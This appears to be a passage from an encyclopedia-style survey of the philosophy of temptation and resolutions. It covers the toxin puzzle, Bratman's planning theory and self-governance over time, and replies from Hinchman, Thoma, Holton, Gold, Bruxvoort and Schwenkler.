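Edward Hinchman challenges the condition from the opposite direction. Suppose the person offered the million also has an important lecture to give the next afternoon. A serious objection to their argument has just occurred to them, and they need every minute to deal with it. Reconsidering whether to drink the toxin would distract them so badly that it would be worse for them than a day's illness. They will not feel the effects of the toxin until that night. They therefore expect that, if they form the intention, they will reasonably carry it out without thinking about it again.

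Hinchman argues that this version passes Bratman's test. The person won't regret drinking, because they kept their mind on the lecture, but if they don't drink, it will be because they reconsidered, and they will regret that. To cover the case where they forget to drink, Hinchman supposes that it matters enormously to them to carry out any intention they haven't carefully rethought.

Yet Hinchman thinks they still cannot form the intention. The case amounts to two toxin puzzles, with one prize for forming the intention and another for keeping it without reconsidering. He illustrates this with a second billionaire who pays another million for keeping the intention. Neither prize is a benefit of drinking. If the person stopped to think at noon, they would be relieved to decide not to drink the toxin. Hinchman once defended the opposite verdict, but says he has changed his mind.

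Hinchman objects that the lack of regret has nothing to do with the reasons for which the person would intend to drink. He wants to keep the idea of looking back but connect it to self-trust. On his view, carrying out an intention without reconsidering means trusting the self who formed it, and the person forming it must expect that trust to be reasonable. In a later paper, *What on Earth Was I Thinking* (2017), he calls the regret people try to avoid here "trust-regret".

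Bratman could first question whether the example meets his condition. Hinchman states the clause about keeping the plan as an absence of regret, whereas Holton's version requires the person to be glad they kept it. A lecturer might be relieved to have stayed focused without being glad to have drunk a toxin. Hinchman also grants that the lecturer would regret reconsidering, not failing to drink. But Hinchman could weaken this reply by adjusting the story, since a large enough prize for keeping the intention would make most people glad that they kept it.

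A better reply uses a distinction from Holton's next set of lecture notes. On a weak version of the linking principle, people should not form an intention if they believe they should reconsider and revise it when the time comes. On a strong version, they should not form one if they believe they should revise it *if* they were to reconsider. The lecturer satisfies the weak version, because they should not reconsider, but violates the strong one, because reconsidering would lead them not to drink the toxin.

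Bratman could adopt the strong version and use the no-regret condition to work out what reconsidering would rationally lead to. By the time the lecturer reopens the question, they have already been distracted. Dropping the plan then does no further harm, and they will not regret not drinking the toxin. When Ann reopens the question, the reading is still ahead of her and she would regret losing it. This gives the right result in both cases, but the strong version forbids a person to form an intention that they expect to keep for good reason, merely because of what they would do if they reconsidered. Hinchman would also be right that the two regret clauses, taken alone, do not separate temptation from every toxin case.

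### Which preferences set the standard?

So far the argument has assumed that Ann's preference for the second beer at least normally determines what it is rational for her to do. Thoma asks why it should. She calls this assumption preference-based instrumental rationality, the view that people act rationally by doing well according to their preferences among the possible outcomes. On her understanding, only their preferences at the time of action count. A requirement to serve their past or future preferences, even when they don't care about them, would have to come from something other than instrumental rationality. If she is right, Ann's later regret cannot by itself make it instrumentally rational to stop at one beer.

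Preferences may instead be a summary of a person's underlying desires and concerns, and a summary can be wrong. Thoma often finds that her overall view of her options has left out something she cares about. Perhaps Ann always cares more about her evening with a book than about a second beer, and her preference after one beer is briefly mistaken. If so, she has an ordinary instrumental reason to stop, and needs no special principle about plans or regret. The regret she expects after dinner would be evidence of what she cared about when she was deciding whether to drink.

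A brief preference can also reflect what a person truly cares about better than an earlier resolution does. Thoma takes an example from the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, in which a woman decides, on good information, to give birth without an epidural, then asks for one during labour. Her request may be such a preference, but if she would later be glad she had held out and would regret giving in, the no-regret condition supports refusing the epidural unless something else outweighs it.

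Thoma allows for an intermediate case, in which Ann's underlying concerns support either ranking equally well and neither her preference before dinner nor her preference at the table is a mistake. Ann would then have a reason to stick to one ranking, because switching between them could leave her with an evening that is worse by both, such as one with no beer at all. Thoma thinks this describes only some real temptations. If Ann's deepest concerns change with the first beer, Thoma sees no argument from instrumental rationality alone that she must refuse the second.

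## From regret to self-governance over time

By 2002, when he presented *Temptation Revisited* at a workshop in Amsterdam, Bratman was looking for a firmer basis for the authority of regret. He published a short version in 2005 as *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* and the full essay in 2007. In both, he considers a policy on drinking at every dinner instead of a plan for one evening.

### The one-glass policy

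The diner in these essays adopts a policy of having one glass of wine with dinner, because a second would spoil the work they value doing afterward. In the middle of dinner, they come to value having a second glass tonight more than stopping at one. They still value a pattern of one glass at each dinner more than a pattern of two, so, like the pianist, they want an exception only for tonight. Bratman offers two arguments for refusing the exception.

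One is about what he calls agential authority. If instrumental rationality means acting well by one's own lights, it matters which of a person's attitudes make up their own outlook and which are only passing "wiggles in the psychic stew". Attitudes with agential authority settle where the person stands when their attitudes conflict. Bratman identifies them by drawing on a view that goes back to John Locke, on which psychological links make someone the same person over time. Attitudes that create and support these links have a strong claim to authority.

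Valuing something normally supports these links. In a basic case, Bratman says, to value productive work is to have a policy of treating it as a reason when deciding what to do, and that policy shapes thought and action for a long time. But valuing a second glass just this once only gives the wine extra weight in tonight's deliberation. The one-glass policy organises every dinner, so it has the better claim to represent where the diner stands. Bratman concludes that it may be rational to follow the policy even though the diner now ranks a second glass higher.

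The difficulty is that wise exceptions to the policy, like foolish ones, concern a single occasion. Suppose the diner's oldest friend arrives from abroad, and the diner judges that a long evening together is worth more than the work. Like a judgement made under temptation, this one does not organise the diner's life beyond that evening, yet it may reflect where the diner stands. Bratman claims only that there is a case for giving the policy priority. That allows for such evenings but does not explain how to tell them from ordinary temptation.

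Hinchman questions the appeal to identity, doubting that there is a "metaphysical imperative" to maintain one's identity through time. He distinguishes the requirement that the same person perform an action throughout from the requirement that the action be a single performance. A diner who orders a second glass is still the person who adopted the policy, and has at most failed to finish something they were doing.

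Bratman's other argument starts from the presumption in favour of keeping a policy, which a present ranking normally overcomes. He takes this presumption to place the burden of proof on any challenge to the policy, provided the diner does not distrust how they adopted it, but not to be a further reason to stop at one glass. A planning agent also normally identifies with how they will see things later. Knowing that they would regret acting on tonight's ranking and would be glad to have kept the policy can therefore "delegitimize" the ranking for the diner, in which case the challenge fails and the policy stands by default.

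Regret has less to do here than in Ann's case, because it only has to disqualify the ranking that favours the wine, not outweigh the wine. This helps with the complaint that Ann could already have counted her regret when she ranked the beer first, because a disqualified ranking has no force however carefully she made it. It is still unclear, though, why an attitude the diner will have at ten o'clock should disqualify the one they have at eight. The diner must also foresee the regret, and Schwenkler (2024) observes in *How Temptation Works* that people in the grip of temptation are often confident that giving in will make them happy, and are sometimes right.

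### A resolution before the party

In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, included in a 2018 collection, Bratman turns to a single resolution. A guest expects to be tempted to drink heavily at a party tonight. This morning they think that would be a bad idea and resolve to have one glass. Like Ann, they foresee that their evaluation will shift and that they will regret it if they drink heavily.

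Bratman now asks whether the guest can resist and still be governing themselves. On his account, people govern themselves at a given moment when they act from their standpoint, meaning the concerns, policies and plans that make up where they stand on a practical question. To govern themselves over time, they must do this at each moment along the way, and their plans must connect those moments. Ulysses successfully manages himself when he ties himself to the mast to get past the sirens, but he does not govern himself over time, because he cannot act from his standpoint while the sirens call.

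Both of the guest's options seem to fall short of self-governance over time. If they keep the resolution, they act against what they now judge best, which is normally a failure of self-governance at that moment. If they drink heavily, they break the connection with the morning's plan. Yet keeping a resolution through willpower seems to be a central case of governing oneself over time.

Bratman had tried to solve this by giving the earlier commitment more authority than the present evaluation. He now says in a note that his efforts in *Temptation Revisited* do not apply generally enough. One reason may be that the guest at the party has only a resolution about tonight, not a policy for parties, so Bratman can no longer contrast a lasting policy with a passing exception. He also considers whether the guest might correct their judgement by bringing it closer to the ones they made in the morning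 and will make tomorrow. But that correction would work the same way without a resolution, and Bratman wants to know what difference the resolution makes.

So Bratman adds a third element, an end, meaning something a person cares about for its own sake. The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had suggested that people might simply value steadfastness, but Bratman worries that this would be a concern with mere mental tidiness. Thomas Kelly had argued that people can sensibly want their past efforts not to have been in vain, but that covers only resolutions that have already taken some effort, and the guest may have done nothing yet except decide. Bratman chooses self-governance over time as the end. He thinks it is plausibly worth wanting and best explains how willpower can be a form of self-governance.

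### How the end can change a ranking

The end, self-governance over time, applies only when the person is engaged in a planned activity and their standpoint would support a choice that keeps their plans connected over time. It is not a wish for as much self-governance as possible, which would count against taking a nap. The end also refers to itself, because the standpoint that has to support the choice includes this end.

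This sounds circular, but some invented numbers may help. Suppose the guest's other concerns at the party favour heavy drinking by five points. To test whether the end of self-governance over time applies, we provisionally include it in the guest's standpoint. If the end is worth eight points to the guest, that standpoint favours stopping at one glass by three, so the condition holds, and the end applies and supports stopping. If it is worth only two points, the standpoint still favours heavy drinking by three, so the condition fails and the end gives the resolution no support.

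When the end of self-governance over time applies, it first changes the guest's standpoint, which affects what matters to them and therefore how they rank another drink. Once the standpoint favours keeping the resolution, the guest can come to prefer stopping to drinking, so their choice to stop satisfies even the standard view. This is a large change from Bratman's earlier essays, in which Ann and the diner stop while still preferring to drink. A side bet can have the same result, but it requires changing one's circumstances beforehand, whereas the guest needs only to consider, at the party, something they already care about.

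A guest who cares more about other ends than about governing themselves over time may decisively reject the morning's plan. They still govern themselves at that moment, though not over time.

Bratman also applies the end of self-governance over time to a case without temptation. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French, and who cannot compare the values on either side. Suppose he decides to stay, then changes his mind and decides to fight. Each decision reflects something he values, but he has shuffled between them without learning anything new. Once he has decided to stay, the end of self-governance over time favours staying.

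### Acting together with oneself

Bratman explains why a connection between the morning's plan and the evening's choice is valuable by comparing it to the connection between people who act together. When two people paint a house together, each intends that they paint it, and that they do so partly because of the other's intention. They respond to each other and fit their detailed plans together. Each knows that neither intention would last without the other, both expect to succeed if they both keep their intentions, and all of this is common knowledge between them.

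One person's plan for a day has much the same structure. In the morning, the guest intends to stop at one glass, and to do so through an intention they will still have at the party. If they keep the resolution, they do so to carry out their morning intention, and whatever they decide in between has to fit with it. Bratman says, metaphorically, that such a person is acting "together" with themselves at different times. The metaphor does not require several selves or a bargain between them. The match is imperfect, since what the guest does in the evening cannot influence what they intended that morning. But generations can build a cathedral together even though the later builders cannot influence the earlier ones.

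People can also do foolish things together. Someone who intends on Monday to drink the toxin and drinks it on Wednesday has connected the two days in this way, so the end of self-governance over time might seem to support drinking it. Bratman answers by appealing to plan's end, when the person looks back on what they did. He does not rely on the claim that avoiding sickness matters more, because he has allowed that the end of self-governance can outweigh the wish for more wine, and he sees no principled reason why it should always lose to the wish to stay well. The guest who stops at one glass acts together with their earlier self that morning and with their later self, who looks back without regret. The person who drinks the toxin will look back with regret, so drinking it does not fit the plan as a whole and self-governance does not support it. Foreseen regret thus remains part of what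 connects a person's plans in the theory, and the doubts that Hinchman raised with the example of the toxin before a lecture still apply.

### Guests who do not care

Some guests may not have the end of governing themselves over time. Gold (2021), in *Guard against temptation*, notes that Bratman does not treat having this end as a requirement of rationality. Bratman thinks there are good reasons to be a planning agent, and that planning agents who reflect on how they govern themselves can see that the end belongs to a stable outlook. But it seems to follow that guests who don't care about governing themselves over time, and who fail to do so because they now prefer to drink heavily, need not be irrational.

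Sarah Paul, a philosopher whom Bruxvoort quotes, writes that "most of us do not care about perfect self-governance, even as an ideal", and that people also value spontaneity and losing control. Bratman can accept this, since the end of self-governance over time is one concern among many. But people often go to parties to lose a little control, so this end may carry least weight at a party, when the guest most needs it to keep to the drinking limit.

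Treating self-governance over time as an end also revives the worry about bootstrapping. Bratman (2021), replying to Sergio Tenenbaum in *Planning, time, and self-governance*, denies that his view must lead to any unacceptable form of it. The guest's resolution does gain weight from this end, but only if the guest cares about self-governance over time and would not later regret keeping the resolution, which excludes many foolish resolutions.

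In the same exchange, Chrisoula Andreou disputed how Bratman's main case supports his conclusion. Andreou argued that on one reading the case is not clearly one of giving in to temptation, and that on another it raises somewhat different difficulties from those Bratman describes, which his solution does not directly address. The one-glass diner shows how such a doubt can arise. The diner prefers the general pattern of one glass throughout. If a single exception does the pattern no harm, it is hard to see what is wrong with making one. If exceptions add up, the diner's problem is how to make individual choices fit a preference they still have.

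Bratman replied that a general assessment in favour of a pattern is common and important but need not play a fundamental role in keeping a resolution. The party example fits this reply better than the dinner example, because Bratman describes how the guest evaluates drinking tonight without mentioning any view about parties in general.

### Refusing to reopen the question

Richard Holton thinks people resist temptation mainly by not reaching the new ranking. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, he describes a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to do something and another not to let that intention be deflected. His example is Homer, who resolves to run every day. When the alarm goes off on Saturday, Homer is comfortable in bed and begins to wonder whether he wants to be an early-morning runner at all. If he is resolute, he brushes the question aside and gets up because he has resolved to run.

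In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton attributes this to willpower, which he regards as a separate faculty and not just a stronger desire. He points to evidence that people who control their emotions or attention against their inclinations show physical signs of effort, such as a faster pulse and higher blood pressure. He considers some persistence mere stubbornness, as when someone resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like, and holds out despite an enormous thirst.

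Holton accepts that if Homer did reconsider, it would be rational for him to change his mind, so his account depends on Homer not reopening the question. Paul objected in 2011 that a tempting drink already raises the question of whether to have it, and that "revision will be well-nigh automatic" after that (quoted in Liberman's 2016 *Reconsidering Resolutions*). Bratman cites Paul's review when he says that people often do reconsider, and he wants to explain how they can still resist. Gold adds that anyone who remembers resolving against a second biscuit can easily infer that they now think it would be better to have one. Holton does allow people to think about the matter, provided they do not seriously reopen it and form a new judgement, but Paul finds this state of mind very difficult to maintain.

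Liberman explains why an extra intention not to reconsider may not help. Suppose someone has resolved not to eat donuts, also intends not to reconsider, and is offered one. Temptation gives them an apparent reason to eat it. To eat it without being irrational, they must intend to eat it, which requires reconsidering and giving up their intention not to. The apparent reason to eat the donut is therefore also an apparent reason to drop the intention not to reconsider. Liberman would replace that intention with a desire not to reconsider, which people can have for a separate reason, such as caring about being someone who carries out their plans.

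Bruxvoort replies that temptation can weaken this desire as well. Being effective may matter little to someone who is longing for a donut, and effective people do not keep every resolution anyway. A similar doubt applies to Bratman's end, which can change the guest's ranking only if it stays important to them at the party while their other evaluations shift.

### A team with one member

Gold offers a way to resist temptation even after someone has started to reconsider what to do. She treats a person as a team whose members are that person at different times. Her example uses biscuits because wine might cloud the judgement. Someone wants one biscuit with their coffee, but after eating it prefers to have another. If they ask what they should do, considered only as they are at that moment, the answer is to eat the second biscuit. They can also ask what the person who exists over time should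 do, and then play their part. The best plan for that person is to have one biscuit, so their part is to stop.

This involves more than caring about one's later selves. Suppose a student must work a minimum number of hours to pass an exam. They may care equally about themselves at every future time and still see no point in working tonight, because one evening's work achieves nothing unless they also work on enough other evenings. A student who reasons as a team member looks for the best combination of evenings and does tonight's share. For Gold, an intention is a plan that a person works out and stores in memory for later. Remembering it may also prompt them to think as a member of the team.

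On Gold's account, only the person's momentary judgement changes, while the judgement of the person over time stays the same. But she accepts that either choice can be instrumentally rational, depending on which point of view someone takes. Instrumental reasoning cannot choose between the two points of view, because each has its own ends. Appealing to the greater overall benefit does not help either, since the same appeal might equally support identifying with a larger group, or with humanity. To show that people ought to resist temptation, Gold looks beyond instrumental rationality, to the unity that long projects require or to Bratman's end of self-governance. Someone who cares about neither may see no reason to join the team, just as the indifferent guest sees no reason to keep the resolution.

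### Giving in without a change of mind

In 2023, Bruxvoort drew a more general lesson from the troubles of Holton's and Liberman's accounts. She argues that temptation presents reasons and makes them vivid, rather than acting as an outside force that a strong enough barrier could hold off. In one example, Bri has resolved to eat at home all weekend to save money when a friend invites her to her favourite restaurant. The food and the company are real reasons to go, and if Bri weighs her reasons on Friday afternoon, the savings may look small. Bruxvoort thinks Bri needs the virtue of resolve. Resolute people remember why they made a resolution, anticipate how they would feel if they dropped it, and mostly want to do what they have resolved to do. They can cultivate such wants, for instance by running to favourite music until they begin to enjoy running.

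This is good advice for the months before a party. It is less useful to a guest who is already there and wants another drink, and Bruxvoort largely sets aside whether that guest has reason to refuse. The picture of temptation as a force also has defenders. Andreou has argued in separate work that some poor self-control is a kind of self-micromanagement. *Managing temptation*, a comment on that argument, argues that both poor management and diminished self-control are needed to explain such cases.

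Schwenkler describes people who give in without revoking their decision. He imagines deciding to finish a section of a paper before he teaches at noon. He gets coffee, answers emails, reads a chapter of a new book and tidies his bibliography. Any of these can be part of a productive morning, and he never decides not to write, but by noon he has added only a paragraph and a footnote. Similarly, someone may go out intending not to drink too much. One drink is not too much, nor is a second, and they intend only to sip the third. By the end of the evening they have broken their plan, though no single drink need have broken it.

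Schwenkler argues that Bratman and Holton overlook this because they focus on plans that specify exactly what to do. Refusing to reconsider does not help someone who has no wish to reconsider, and people who think they are keeping their plan do not expect to regret breaking it. A precise limit such as one glass leaves less room for this, but even the pianist who plans to drink nothing could tell himself that a sip out of politeness does not count. Schwenkler doubts that more rules would remove the problem, since people need judgement to apply them, and following a rule too rigidly can defeat its purpose. This does not refute Bratman's argument about the party guest, who knows that another glass would break the resolution, but many guests will pour that glass without thinking of it as a second one.
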